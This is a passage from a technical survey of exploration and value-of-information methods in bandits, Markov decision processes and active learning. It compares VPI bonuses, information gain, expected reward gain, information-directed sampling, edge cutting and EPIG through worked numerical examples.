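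In a bandit, every arm normally remains available after each sample. Tuisov gives this as the reason repeated one-step choices can work well there, though they are not always optimal.

### A bonus for the value of perfect information

In a Markov decision process, the value of an action depends on everything that could follow it, so the agent can't just compare a few averages. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, first presented in 1999, Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013) handle this by asking what the agent would gain by learning an action's true long-run value. Let q be that value, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. The agent doesn't know q, but its belief about the world implies a probability distribution for it.

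Learning q helps only if it changes what the agent does. Let m₁ and m₂ be the expected values of the best and second-best actions. If the true value turns out to be x, the gain is

- x − m₁, if the action was not the favourite and x is above m₁;
- m₂ − x, if the action was the favourite and x is below m₂;
- 0 in all other cases.

Averaging this gain over the distribution of q gives the value of perfect information about the action, VPI(u). Trying the action costs the agent m₁ − E[q] in expected value. Choosing the action with the largest VPI net of this cost is the same as choosing the one that maximises

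E[q] + VPI(u).

For example, suppose one action is certain to be worth 10. Another is worth 24 with probability 0.2 and 4 otherwise, so its expected value is 8, 2 less than the first. Learning its true value would bring a gain of 14 with probability 0.2, so its VPI is 2.8. Its score is therefore 10.8, higher than the first action's 10, and the agent tries it. As the agent becomes more certain of all the values, the VPI bonuses shrink towards zero and it takes the action with the highest expected value.

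A single try rarely reveals an action's true value, so VPI is only an upper bound on the action's one-step value. The bonus overstates what the agent will learn from the next observation, but leaves out any further tests the action would make possible. The first error makes the bonus too high and the second makes it too low, but they need not cancel.

The agent estimates the distribution of q by sampling possible worlds from its belief and computing the optimal action values in each. It then averages the gains across these worlds. Solving new worlds at every step takes a lot of computation, so Dearden and colleagues also tried two methods that need less. One keeps the same worlds and gives more weight to those that better predicted the latest observation. The other, called repair, redraws only the part of each world that the observation concerned and then updates the affected action values.

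They tested these methods in two small mazes, with 18 and 56 states, where the agent earned 1 for each flag it delivered and lost 10 if it entered a trap. They compared the methods with prioritized sweeping, an established method that learns a single best estimate of the world. In the smaller maze, the new methods earned more unless they used very few samples. The agent visited the trap a few times, concluded that it was probably bad and then avoided it. In the larger maze, the new methods also did better early in learning. Solving fresh worlds worked best there but took about ten times as much computation as repair. The reweighting method did not always settle on a policy. The results are averages over ten runs in mazes much smaller than most practical problems.

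### Why a Bayes-optimal agent needs no bonus

An agent that plans over its future beliefs doesn't need a separate term for exploration. Its value in state s with belief β is

V(β, s) = max_u { E[r | β, s, u] + γ × E[V(β′, s′) | β, s, u] },

where r is the next reward, γ is the discount factor, and β′ and s′ are the next belief and state. If an action tells the agent something useful, the agent will be able to choose better from belief β′, so V(β′, s′) will be higher on average. The equation already counts what the test is worth, and adding a bonus would count it twice.

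For example, in the two-armed bandit from the first section, a player that considers only the next payoff abandons arm 2 after one zero, although the player still assigns a probability of 0.25 to arm 2 being the better arm.

Now suppose the player discounts by 0.99 per round and considers pulling arm 2 until its zeros from now on outnumber its ones, then switching to arm 1 for good. If arm 2 is the better arm, the plan's expected discounted total is 16.8 higher than that of always pulling arm 1. If arm 2 is the worse arm, the plan loses about 0.5, because the zeros usually get ahead quickly. Weighted by the player's belief, the plan gains 0.25 × 16.8 − 0.75 × 0.5, or about 3.8. A Bayes-optimal player does at least as well as any particular plan, so it pulls arm 2 again. It gives up an expected 0.125 on the next pull for a chance at many rounds that average three-quarters.

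Exact planning is difficult because of the number of beliefs the agent has to consider. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem for arms that pay either 0 or 1. The belief about each arm depends on how many ones and how many zeros it has returned, so with K arms and n rounds the number of possible beliefs grows as n to the power 2K. With six arms and 10,000 rounds, there are about 2 × 10³⁹ of them. The Gittins index avoids this growth for discounted bandits with independent arms, but it doesn't extend to general Markov decision processes. For those, planning exactly means solving what Dearden and colleagues call an "extremely large" decision process whose states are beliefs.

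### Paying to observe rewards

Krueger and colleagues studied an agent that must decide when information is worth having. The agent earns a reward at every step but sees it only if it accepts a fixed deduction, and its goal is to maximise total reward minus total deductions. The setting represents cases in which feedback is expensive, such as a clinical trial where doctors have to run tests to find out how a patient responded.

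Paying to see a reward never increases that reward, so it always lowers the agent's net reward for the current step. Rules such as Thompson sampling, which choose the action that would be best under a sampled hypothesis, therefore can't be used to decide when to pay. The fee also makes worst-case regret grow faster. With ordinary bandits, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds, because an agent loses little while it compares two arms with nearly equal average rewards. Here the agent pays the full fee for each observation however close the arms are, and regret grows as the number of rounds to the power two-thirds.

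In the bandit version, the best strategy is to pay for a while and then stop for good. A round without an observation leaves the agent with the same belief and less time to use anything it might learn, so if paying wasn't worthwhile before, it won't be now. Krueger and colleagues' rule for when to stop looks several observations ahead, because a single one rarely changes which arm looks best. The agent keeps paying while

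price × m < α × R,

where m is roughly how many observations in a row the second-best arm would need to catch up, R is the regret the agent expects if it commits now, and α is an adjustable setting. In simulations with 10,000 rounds and prices of 2 and 50, the rule never quite beat the alternatives, but its performance was more consistent across prices.

For Markov decision processes, they estimated the value of knowing each reward by comparing an agent that knew it with one that didn't. The number of times the agent would pay to see a reward was proportional to this value and to the number of episodes left, and inversely proportional to the price. They tried this in a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent must walk the corridor whatever it does, so the rewards there can't affect its choices, and only those past the fork are worth paying to see. As expected, the value-based methods did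 better here because they didn't pay to see the corridor's rewards.

The value-based agents did worse in a chain of ten states with a reward only at the end. They collected more reward but spent too much on observations. The better methods simulated whole strategies, such as paying for observations on the first N visits to each state, and chose the one with the best simulated result. An agent that never paid did remarkably well when the price was high, which Krueger and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic prior. They warn against reading the results as a rigorous evaluation. They based each estimate on a single sampled environment, which is a weakness because a reward that matters in some possible environments may not matter in the sampled one.

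### Estimating information value from past experience

All the methods so far compute the value of a test from an explicit belief about the world. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating it from records of past behaviour instead. In its example, a robot has to unplug several identical connectors before it replaces a control board. If the robot looks at the arrangement first, it can put each cable back in the right socket hundreds of steps later. Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble connecting the early look with the eventual success.

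In this proposal, the agent first learns action values from complete records. It then hides parts of each record and learns what it would have chosen without the hidden observation, and how well that choice would have turned out. The observation's information value for the later decision is the difference between the expected reward with it and without it. Hiding an observation simulates not having looked, so the agent doesn't need separate episodes in which it failed to look.

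Strauss and colleagues prove that looking is worth at least the sum of three amounts: the rewards the agent expects before the later decision, the discounted value of making that decision without the observation, and the discounted information value. If the agent used this sum as a minimum when learning the value of looking, credit would reach the early action directly instead of passing back one step at a time. The proof assumes exact values, so errors in the agent's estimates could push the minimum above the true value.

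They have not yet implemented this method. Their pilot experiment tested only a related system for retrieving memories, which they trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. On a task where an agent has to remember an object it saw earlier, the system reached an average return of 0.95 after 590,000 steps, compared with 940,000 for a system that looked up memories by their absolute position. An agent with no retrieval system needed 1.38 million steps. It got around its short memory with tricks such as waiting a different number of steps depending on which object it had seen. The pilot suggests that the retrieval system is efficient, but doesn't show whether the estimates of information value would work.

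### The case for seeking reward

An agent that uses expected reward gain runs only tests that could change its decision. It has no reason to study the corridor in Krueger and colleagues' example, however uncertain it is about the rewards there. Watching television static also has zero expected reward gain, even before the agent has learned the mix of colours, unless some reward depends on that mix.

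The score is also in the same units as the reward, so the agent can directly subtract any reward it loses by running a test. With information gain, somebody has to choose how much reward a bit is worth. In the example, X provides more bits than Y but raises the expected reward by less, so no fixed amount of reward per bit gives the right value for both.

These advantages depend on knowing the payoffs. If c had a payoff of 12 under C instead of 6, for example, Y would score 0.60 instead of 0.30. An agent that explores before it has a task has no payoffs to put into the formula. Even with the right payoffs, most practical versions of the rule look only one step ahead, so they can give a score of zero to a test that would increase expected reward only in combination with later tests.

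## Where the two scores rank tests differently

In the three-hypothesis example, test X checks whether A is true and provides 0.993 bits of information, while test Y checks whether C is true and provides 0.286 bits. But the expected reward gain is 0.30 for Y and 0.04 for X. An agent that can run only one test and chooses it by information gain will therefore run X, and get about 13 per cent of the expected reward gain it would get from Y.

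Whether running X is a mistake depends on what the agent has to do afterwards. Suppose it instead earns 1 for naming the true hypothesis and 0 otherwise. It will name the most probable one, so without a test it is right with probability 0.55. X raises this to 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.889 = 0.95, and Y to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.579 = 0.60. The expected reward gain is now 0.40 for X and 0.05 for Y, so X ranks higher on both scores.

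### When the scores agree, and how far apart they can be

Tuisov identifies a decision problem in which the two scores are always equal. The agent must report a probability for every hypothesis, and it loses −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true one. If its belief is p and it reports q, its expected loss is

−Σₕ p(h) log₂ q(h) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q).

The KL divergence is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the agent minimizes its expected loss by reporting its actual belief. Its expected loss is then the entropy of that belief. A test lowers the expected loss from the current entropy to the average entropy after the test, and the information gain is the size of this reduction.

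Under other losses, the scores can disagree by any margin. Tuisov proves this with two independent hidden bits. The first is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second is 1 with probability q < 1/2. The agent must guess both bits but can look at only one before guessing. The loss is a small amount ε for a wrong guess about the first bit and 1 for a wrong guess about the second.

Looking at the first bit provides one bit of information. Looking at the second provides less, because the agent already has a good idea of its value, so the information-gain rule selects the first. Without looking, the agent would guess the first bit wrongly half the time, so looking at it raises expected reward by ε/2. The agent would guess 0 for the second bit and be wrong with probability q, so looking at it raises expected reward by q. The information-gain rule therefore obtains a fraction ε/(2q) of the best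 available gain in reward. With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.002, it selects the test that provides 1 bit over the one that provides 0.469 bits, and obtains 1 per cent of that gain. For a fixed q, the fraction approaches zero as ε does.

A low information gain does limit what a test can be worth, though. If no decision can lose more than L_max, and information is in nats (one bit is 0.693 nats), Tuisov proves that

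RG(u) ≤ L_max × √(IG(u) / 2).

In the proof, let δ be the largest change that a result makes to the probability of any set of hypotheses. The expected loss of any given decision then changes by at most L_max × δ, and so does the expected loss of the best decision. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between the beliefs before and after the result. The information gain is the average of this divergence over the possible results. Since an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, the average δ is at most the square root of half the information gain.

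In the three-hypothesis example, the largest regret is 6, from failing to choose c when C is true. The cap is 3.52 for X and 1.89 for Y. Both are far above the actual values of 0.04 and 0.30, and their order is wrong. The cap is more useful for discarding tests than for ranking them, but the square root makes it weak even for that. A test that provides only 0.001 nats could still be worth up to 0.13 here. If the reward for c under C were six million, the cap would exclude almost nothing.

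### Seeking information about the best action

One remedy is to measure information about which action is best instead of about the whole hidden parameter. For each action, the agent adds up the probabilities of the hypotheses under which that action is best. This gives a probability distribution over actions, and the agent scores a test by the expected reduction in that distribution's entropy.

*Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) illustrates the benefit of this with a shop that repeatedly offers a customer a selection from n products. The customer values one product at 1, another at 1/2, another at 1/3 and so on, in an order the shop doesn't know. The customer always takes their favourite of the products on offer, and the shop earns that product's value. The best selection is all n products, whatever the order, because it always includes the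 one valued at 1.

Suppose the shop scores a selection by its expected reward plus λ times its information about the whole order. It first offers everything, earns 1 and learns the customer's favourite product. If it offered everything again, it would earn 1 and learn nothing, for a score of 1. Offering everything except the favourite would earn only 1/2 but reveal the second favourite, for a score of 1/2 + λ ln(n − 1). With 1,000 products and λ at 0.2, that score is 1.88, so the shop withholds the product the customer most wants. It keeps giving up reward to learn more of the order as long as the information term outweighs the loss. If that term counted only information about which selection is best, it would be zero from the start, and the shop would keep offering the full range.

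The remedy doesn't help with the two hidden bits. The best decision there is to guess the correct pair, so each combination of bits has a different best decision, and information about the decision is the same as information about the bits. The same is true of A, B and C. Information about which action is best doesn't measure how much reward depends on the choice.

For the same reason, a test can have value even if it gives no information about which action is best. Suppose there are four equally likely hypotheses, under which action *a* pays 10 more, 1 less, 1 more and 10 less than action *b*, respectively. A test reveals whether the true hypothesis is one of the first two or one of the last two. Either result leaves *a* and *b* equally likely to be best, so the test gives no information about the best action. But the agent should choose *a* after the first result and *b* after the second,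 which reduces its expected regret from 2.75 to 0.5. Tuisov's cap does not apply to this narrower kind of information unless the best action also determines the size of every loss.

### Information-directed sampling

An agent that earns rewards as it learns also has to decide how much reward to give up for information. Russo and Van Roy propose a rule called information-directed sampling. In each round, let Δ(u) be the expected regret of action u in that round alone, and let g(u) be its information gain about the best action. The agent chooses the probabilities π with which it will take the various actions so as to minimise

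Δ(π)² / g(π),

where Δ(π) and g(π) are the averages of Δ and g under those probabilities. An action can score well because it costs little or because it reveals a lot.

The square comes from the argument that bounds total regret. Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number Ψ, so that the regret in round t is at most √(Ψ × gₜ). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of these square roots over T rounds is at most √(Ψ × T × Σgₜ). The agent can't expect to learn more about the best action than there was to learn, so the expected sum of the gₜ is at most H(A*), the initial entropy of the best action. Therefore

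expected regret ≤ √(Ψ × H(A*) × T).

If rewards vary by at most 1 and there are K actions, Ψ is at most K/2. Russo and Van Roy had already shown that Thompson sampling's ratio stays within this limit. Information-directed sampling minimises the ratio, so its own can't be higher. With ten actions that are equally likely to be best, the regret bound over 10,000 rounds is about 339, or 0.034 per round.

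The rule usually has to randomise, although it never needs to mix more than two actions. In the two-armed bandit from the first section, a greedy player abandons arm 2 after one zero, when the probability that it is the better arm has fallen to 0.25. If an information-directed player with the same belief pulls arm 2 with probability x, its expected regret is 0.0625 + 0.125x and its information gain is 0.143x bits. The ratio of squared expected regret to information gain is lowest at x = 1/2, so the player chooses each arm with equal probability. If the probability that arm 2 is better falls to 0.05, x falls to about 0.056, but it stays above zero as long as the player is uncertain which arm is better.

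Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, study two-hypothesis bandits of this size because the optimal policy can be computed and compared directly with information-directed sampling. When one coin is known to be fair and only the other is uncertain, as in the example above, they find that the regret of information-directed sampling grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, which agrees with the classical lower bounds on regret. In a symmetric problem, where the player learns equally much about both coins from flipping either one, total regret stays bounded.

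They also adapt the rule to discounted rewards and add a setting α between 0 and 1. The player minimises

Δ^(1/α) / I^(1/α − 1),

where I is a weighted sum of the current entropy, with weight 1 − γ, and the information gain, with weight γ. At α = 1 the player is greedy, at α = 1/2 the ratio has the original squared form, and as α approaches 0 the player puts ever more weight on information. Nobody knows the right weighting in general. The optimal player in their examples sometimes picks the more informative coin although it expects a lower payoff from it, and does so over a wider range of beliefs when γ is closer to 1.

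### A poor-looking action that reveals more

In the three-hypothesis example, expected reward gain ranked the better test higher. Russo and Van Roy describe a case in which information gain does. One of eight components is active, and each is equally likely to be active. The agent can select any group of components. If a group of m contains the active one, the reward is 1/m, and otherwise it is 0. The agent can also choose an outside option, which always gives a reward of 1/2 but from which it learns nothing. The best action is to select the active component alone, which gives a reward of 1 every round.

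| Action | Expected payoff this round | Information about the best action (bits) | One-step expected reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| One component | 0.125 | 0.544 | 0.0625 |
| Group of four | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |

Selecting four components scores poorly on two of the three measures. Its average reward is a quarter of the outside option's, and its result can't improve the next decision, because four candidates would remain and guessing among them would yield an average reward of only 1/4. Selecting a single component has a one in eight chance of finding the active one, which would immediately raise the agent's reward from 1/2 to 1.

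With enough rounds left, a knowledge-gradient agent therefore checks the components one at a time, with an expected loss of 3.5 units of reward before it finds the active one. Information-directed sampling halves the candidates each round and finishes in three rounds, with an expected loss of 2.125. With 1,024 components, the expected losses are about 512 and 9. Information-directed sampling never uses the outside option during the search, because that would reduce its information gain by a larger proportion than its squared regret.

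Thompson sampling has the same difficulty as the knowledge gradient here, but for a different reason: it only takes actions that would be best under some hypothesis, and a group of several components is never best. In a related case with K candidates, an extra action never gives the highest reward but always reveals which other action does. Thompson sampling never takes this extra action, so its regret grows in proportion to K, whereas information-directed sampling takes it once and can then choose the best action.

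Such cases are deliberately extreme, but Russo and Van Roy also report that their rule had lower regret than Thompson sampling in simulations of standard bandits, where Thompson sampling is already strong. The rule also has theoretical support in linear bandits, where an action's average payoff is a weighted sum of its known features. All actions share the same unknown weights, so trying one gives the agent information about others. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) gives a version of the rule that needs no prior and scores actions by the evidence they provide against weights that would make a different action best. In the long run, its regret grows at the slowest logarithmic rate possible for the problem. Earlier work had shown that neither Thompson sampling nor rules based on optimistic estimates achieve this rate in linear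 bandits.

### Many hypotheses, one decision

Ignoring decisions can also increase the number of tests an agent runs. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) describes a case with n equally likely hypotheses. One decision is best if any of the first n − 1 hypotheses is true, and another is best if the last is true. Each hypothesis has a test that reveals whether it is true. An agent that only needs to choose correctly should test the last hypothesis and stop.

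All the tests provide the same amount of information about which hypothesis is true, so an agent that ranks them by information gain may run them in order, which takes about n/2 tests on average. This result depends on how the agent breaks ties, unless the last hypothesis has a slightly lower prior probability than the others. Its test then provides slightly less information, and the agent leaves it for the end.

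The information-gain rule is reasonably efficient when the agent has to identify the true hypothesis and the tests are free of error. Golovin and colleagues report that its expected cost is then at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible, where p_min is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. With 100 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is 5.6. The rule wastes tests when it separates hypotheses that the agent doesn't need to tell apart.

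Measuring information about the decision solves this case because the last test then scores highest. But Golovin and colleagues prove that on some other problems, a greedy agent using this score needs on the order of n/log n times as many tests as the best possible strategy. They prove the same for one-step expected reward gain. Both scores fail on these problems because some tests are useful only in combination.

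Suppose an agent should choose a if two independent fair bits are equal and b if they differ. Reading one bit leaves the chance that they are equal at one half, so neither reading alone provides information about the decision or has any expected reward gain, although both together determine the correct choice. Each reading still provides one full bit of information about the pair's values, so an agent that maximizes plain information gain reads both.

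Golovin and colleagues' alternative, equivalence class edge cutting, draws an edge between any two hypotheses that call for different decisions and weights the edge by the product of their probabilities. A test cuts an edge when its result rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The agent runs the test it expects to cut the most weight relative to the resources the test uses, and stops when no edges are left.

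The two fair bits give four hypotheses and four edges, since each of the two equal combinations conflicts with each of the two unequal ones. Reading the first bit rules out two hypotheses and cuts three edges, and reading the second bit cuts the last one. With 100 hypotheses of which only the last calls for a different decision, testing the last hypothesis cuts all 99 edges, whatever the result. Any other test cuts about two on average.

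With this score, a test's expected contribution never rises as other results come in, which isn't true of information about the decision or expected reward gain. The agent therefore can't overlook a test that only later becomes valuable. Golovin and colleagues use this property to prove that the expected cost of testing is at most 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the lowest possible, or about 10 times with 100 equally likely hypotheses. They handle noise by treating each combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of errors as a separate hypothesis. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that noise can leave some of the original edges uncut even after the agent has run every test.

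Golovin and colleagues also compared the scores on the practical problem of finding out which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between gambles. Each test offered a simulated person two gambles, and the person chose with some randomness. Across 1,000 simulated cases with the theories' parameters fixed, a fast approximation to edge cutting identified the right theory most accurately, followed by information gain and then by choosing tests at random. One-step expected reward gain did significantly worse than choosing tests at random, probably because a single noisy answer seldom changes which theory looks most probable, so many useful tests score close to zero. When the parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation, whose assumptions no longer held.

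### Information about the predictions that matter

Many machine-learning problems involve no single decision, but the people building the model know what kind of predictions it will have to make. In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled, often because labels are expensive. A standard method, BALD, chooses the example whose label provides the most information about the model's parameters.

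Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, show that information gain can be useless for prediction. In their example, a model has to learn an unknown smooth curve and predict its height between 0 and 1. The model assumes that heights at nearby points are similar and that heights at distant points are almost unrelated. Measuring the curve at 10, 20 and so on up to 100 provides about half a bit of information about the curve per noisy measurement, or about five bits in all, but hardly changes the predictions between 0 and 1. Adding more points and spacing them further apart makes the total information grow without limit, while the information about the relevant predictions shrinks to zero.

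Their replacement, expected predictive information gain, measures information about the label y* of a randomly drawn target example x*:

EPIG(x) = average over x* of [ H(y* | x*) − Σ_y P(y | x) × H(y* | x*, x, y) ].

The term in brackets is the expected fall in uncertainty about the target's label once the algorithm sees the label y of example x. The formula requires samples of the targets but not their labels. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay's 1992 work.

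The difference matters most when an algorithm chooses from large, uncurated collections. Larger collections contain more unusual examples, which tend to get high BALD scores because little of the model's training data resembles them. In one of Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments, choosing with BALD led to less accurate predictions as the collection grew, and they report that BALD can do worse than random selection. The new score often led to better predictions than BALD across the datasets and models they tried. Its advantage was largest when many examples were irrelevant, but it persisted when the collection matched the targets.

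For classification, maximising this score is the same as minimising the expected logarithmic loss on the target examples after one more label. The score is therefore a version of expected reward gain for an agent whose reward is accurate prediction. Like other one-step scores, it counts only a label's immediate benefit. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) observes that it ignores what a label would reveal about the model's general settings, such as how smooth the curve is. Learning those settings early could make later labels more useful.

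The score does not require an explicit belief about parameters. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to pretrained tabular models, which take labelled examples as input and predict the labels of other examples without further training. The method adds a candidate example to the input with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions for the target examples change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label would change those predictions.

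### A bonus for an agent that already plans

Adding an information bonus to the reward of an agent that already accounts for what it will learn can make it explore too much. In *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization*, Lee, Hou and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to act well under uncertainty about their surroundings. Their method combines the recommendations of several experts, each designed for one possible world, and trains a neural network to correct the result. The network takes the robot's current belief as input and learns to maximise expected long-run reward, so training favours gathering information when doing so increases that reward.

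Lee and colleagues then added a bonus for the expected change in the belief, multiplied by 0, 10 or 100. They measured this change as the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, not the fall in entropy, but the bonus similarly favored learning whether or not the knowledge was useful. When the weight was too high, the robots explored too much and earned less reward.

In one task, a robot had to get through a wall with four doors, each open with probability one half. It could use a sensor, which was more accurate close to the doors, or crash into a door, which carried a larger penalty but showed for certain whether that door was open. Without a bonus for gaining information, the robot learned to drive up to the wall, use its sensor once or twice and go through the nearest open door. With the largest bonus, it crashed into doors more often, because the bonus outweighed the penalty.

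Two other methods, which had no experts to draw on, learned nothing useful in this task and two mazes unless Lee and colleagues gave them an information bonus. With it, they began using the sensor but only partly solved the tasks. An information bonus may therefore help an agent that can't yet tell when information will increase its reward, even if it harms one that can.

### When the rewards come after the data

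If an agent learns its rewards only after it has chosen its tests, a test that looked worthless may turn out to have been the better choice. Suppose the agent in the three-hypothesis example runs Y because of the original rewards, then learns that it will instead earn 1 for naming the true hypothesis. It now expects to earn 0.60, but would expect 0.95 if it had run X.

*What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) studies a repeated version of this problem. An agent acts in a Markov decision process over K episodes and receives a new reward function, or goal, before each one. An adversary may choose the goal after seeing everything the agent has done and observed. The paper compares two ways of adding an exploration bonus to an action's estimated value.

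The first, Bayes-UCBVI, bases the bonus on the agent's uncertainty about the action's value under the current goal. Like the expected reward gain of a test, this bonus depends on a single set of rewards, though the two are different quantities. The second uses information gain about where the action leads, which doesn't depend on the goal. An unmodified information bonus shrinks too fast and can permanently keep the agent from choosing the best action, so Kandemir and Çelikok take its square root and scale it by the range of possible future values.

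An exploration bonus that is large enough for any goal chosen before the agent collects data can be too small for a goal chosen afterwards. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 equally likely states, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If a goal fixed in advance gives a reward of 1 in 50 of those states, the agent's estimate of the action's expected reward is typically off by about 0.005, because the errors for individual states mostly cancel. But an adversary who has seen the data can choose a goal that gives a reward of 1 only in the states that came up less often than expected. The errors then add up, and the agent underestimates the expected reward by about 0.04. If its bonus allows only for the smaller error, the agent may avoid the action even when it is the best one.

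Kandemir and Çelikok prove that under goals chosen in this way, Bayes-UCBVI can keep passing over the best action, and its regret over K episodes grows at least as fast as K/ln K, which is almost in proportion to K. The agent with the scaled information bonus has regret that grows only as √K, apart from logarithmic factors, because its bonus is large enough for every possible goal at once. An agent can create the same problem for itself, without an opponent, by setting its own goals in response to what it has seen.

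In the hardest problems constructed with S states, an adversary that chooses goals as learning proceeds gives any agent about S^(1/4) times as much regret as it would have with a fixed goal. The factor is about √S for agents that don't treat past goals as evidence about the world, including the agent with the information bonus. For 10,000 states, these factors are 10 and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent can do better by using past goals as evidence because an adversary that knows how the world works reveals something about it by its choices. If the adversary fixes the goals before the first episode, there is no extra regret of this kind.

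The result supports a specific form of information seeking, but the comparison is imperfect because the two agents also start from different priors. Other methods offer the same kind of protection by allowing for errors in the whole distribution of next states, using only counts of how often the agent has tried each action. With a fixed goal, the scaled information bonus has a weaker guarantee than Bayes-UCBVI. Its regret bound is larger by a factor of the square root of the number of states an action can lead to, because the agent also spends time learning about differences between states that are irrelevant to its goal.

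## When the information bonus shrinks too fast

An agent that has to earn rewards while it learns can't choose its actions by information gain alone. The simplest remedy is to add the two, so that the agent scores each action by

expected reward + λ × information gain.

Here λ is the exchange rate, the amount of reward the agent treats as worth one bit or nat of information. Active inference, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, scores actions this way. Its exchange rate depends on a setting called the precision, and Kandemir and Çelikok point out that the core theory doesn't specify its value.

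If an agent values each unit of information at a fixed amount of reward, it may stop testing a hypothesis that still matters. This can happen because testing an improbable hypothesis offers little information, even if a lot of reward depends on whether it is true. It can also happen because the information from repeating an action shrinks faster than the error in the agent's estimate of the action's reward.

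### Improbable hypotheses offer few bits

Suppose a test bears only on whether one hypothesis, with probability p, is true. It can't provide more information than the agent's uncertainty about that question, which is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

An error-free test provides h(p) bits of information about a hypothesis with probability p. A noisy test provides less, and repeating it can never bring the total above h(p). When p is 0.001, this limit is 0.011 bits. A positive result from an error-free test would change the agent's belief greatly, but the agent gives that result only a 1 in 1,000 chance.

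The table applies this limit to an error-free test that reduces the agent's reward by 0.06.

| Probability of the hypothesis | Information from the test (bits) | Exchange rate at which the agent runs it (reward per bit) | Stake at which it is worth running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.469 | 0.128 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.743 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 5.26 | 60 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 40.7 | 600 |

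The stake is the extra reward the agent would get from knowing the hypothesis is true, assuming it is. The calculation of the exchange rate doesn't use the stake. For small p, h(p) is close to p × (log₂(1/p) + 1.44), so an agent with an exchange rate of λ behaves as though the stake were λ × (log₂(1/p) + 1.44). With an exchange rate of 0.1 per bit and a probability of 0.001, this implied stake is 1.14, whether the real stake is 60 or six million.

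The three-hypothesis example shows how a shrinking information bonus can stop a search halfway. Suppose a bit is worth 0.1 to the agent, and the agent loses 0.06 for each test it runs. Test X, which reveals whether A is true, provides 0.993 bits, worth 0.099, so the agent runs it. Test Y, which reveals whether C is true, provides 0.286 bits, worth 0.029, so the agent doesn't run it.

If X shows that A is false, B has a probability of 8/9 and C has a probability of 1/9. Y would now provide 0.503 bits, worth 0.050. This is still less than the 0.06 the agent saves by skipping Y, so it stops testing and picks b, which has an expected payoff of 0.889. Running Y first would raise the expected payoff by 0.667, to 1.556, because the agent would choose c and receive 6 if C turned out to be true.

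The agent's mistake was stopping after X. The best plan at these prices also starts with X but continues with Y if A is false, for an expected payoff of 1.163 after costs. Stopping after X has an expected payoff of only 0.89, which is less than the 0.91 expected from picking a without running any test.

Higher stakes would not change the agent's choice of tests, because the payoffs don't affect the information gain. At its exchange rate, the agent spends at most 0.1 for each bit it expects from a test, and the expected information from all its tests together can't exceed the 1.219 bits of entropy in its prior. Its expected spending on tests is therefore at most 0.122, enough for about two tests, whatever the payoffs.

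A rate of 0.12 per bit would have been enough to make the agent run Y here. But a hypothesis with a probability of 0.001 would require a rate of 5.26 per bit. At that rate, the agent would also give up as much as 5.26 in reward to learn the result of a hidden coin flip that affects nothing.

### The gain falls faster than the error

The other problem arises when an agent tries the same action repeatedly. Suppose each try either succeeds or fails, with an unknown success probability s. After n tries, the variance of the agent's belief about s is roughly s(1 − s)/n. The KL divergence between two nearby success probabilities is roughly their squared difference divided by 2s(1 − s). The information gain from one more try is the expected divergence, so it is about 1/(2n) nats, whatever s is. For an action with m possible results, it is about (m − 1)/(2n).

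If a success pays 1 and a failure pays 0, the agent's estimate of the average payoff is typically off by the square root of the variance, which is 1/(2√n) when s = 1/2.

| Tries so far | Gain from the next try (nats) | Typical error in the estimated payoff | Exchange rate at which the bonus equals the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 per nat |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 100 per nat |

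After a hundred times as many tries, the error is ten times smaller, but the information gain is a hundred times smaller. To keep the bonus as large as the error, the exchange rate between information and reward would have to grow as √n, where n is the number of tries.

Suppose the agent can choose between an action that always pays 0.48 and an uncertain one that pays 0.5 on average. In about 18 per cent of runs, the uncertain action succeeds no more than 45 times in its first 100 tries, and the agent then estimates its payoff at 0.451 or less. With an exchange rate of 1 per nat, the information bonus adds only 0.005, which leaves the score well below 0.48. The agent switches to the sure payoff, which gives it no information about the uncertain action, so neither the estimate nor the bonus changes again. It never returns to the better action and loses an average of 0.02 per round.

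### A lock-out theorem

Kandemir and Çelikok prove a general version of this for Markov decision processes in which the agent doesn't know where its actions lead. To avoid abandoning the best action, the agent needs a bonus that is, with high probability, at least the amount by which the agent underestimates that action's value. They call such a bonus a valid confidence width.

A lemma shows that the information gain shrinks too fast to meet this requirement. After n visits, the gain is at most X/(n + n₀ + 1), where X is the number of states and n₀ is the weight of the prior, counted as imaginary visits. But for any sufficiently large n fixed in advance, the agent's estimate is too low by at least σ/(8√n) with a probability of at least 1/64, where σ is the standard deviation of the values of the possible next states. A valid width therefore can't shrink faster than 1/√n. The lemma assumes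 that the next states differ in value, since otherwise it wouldn't matter which of them the agent reached.

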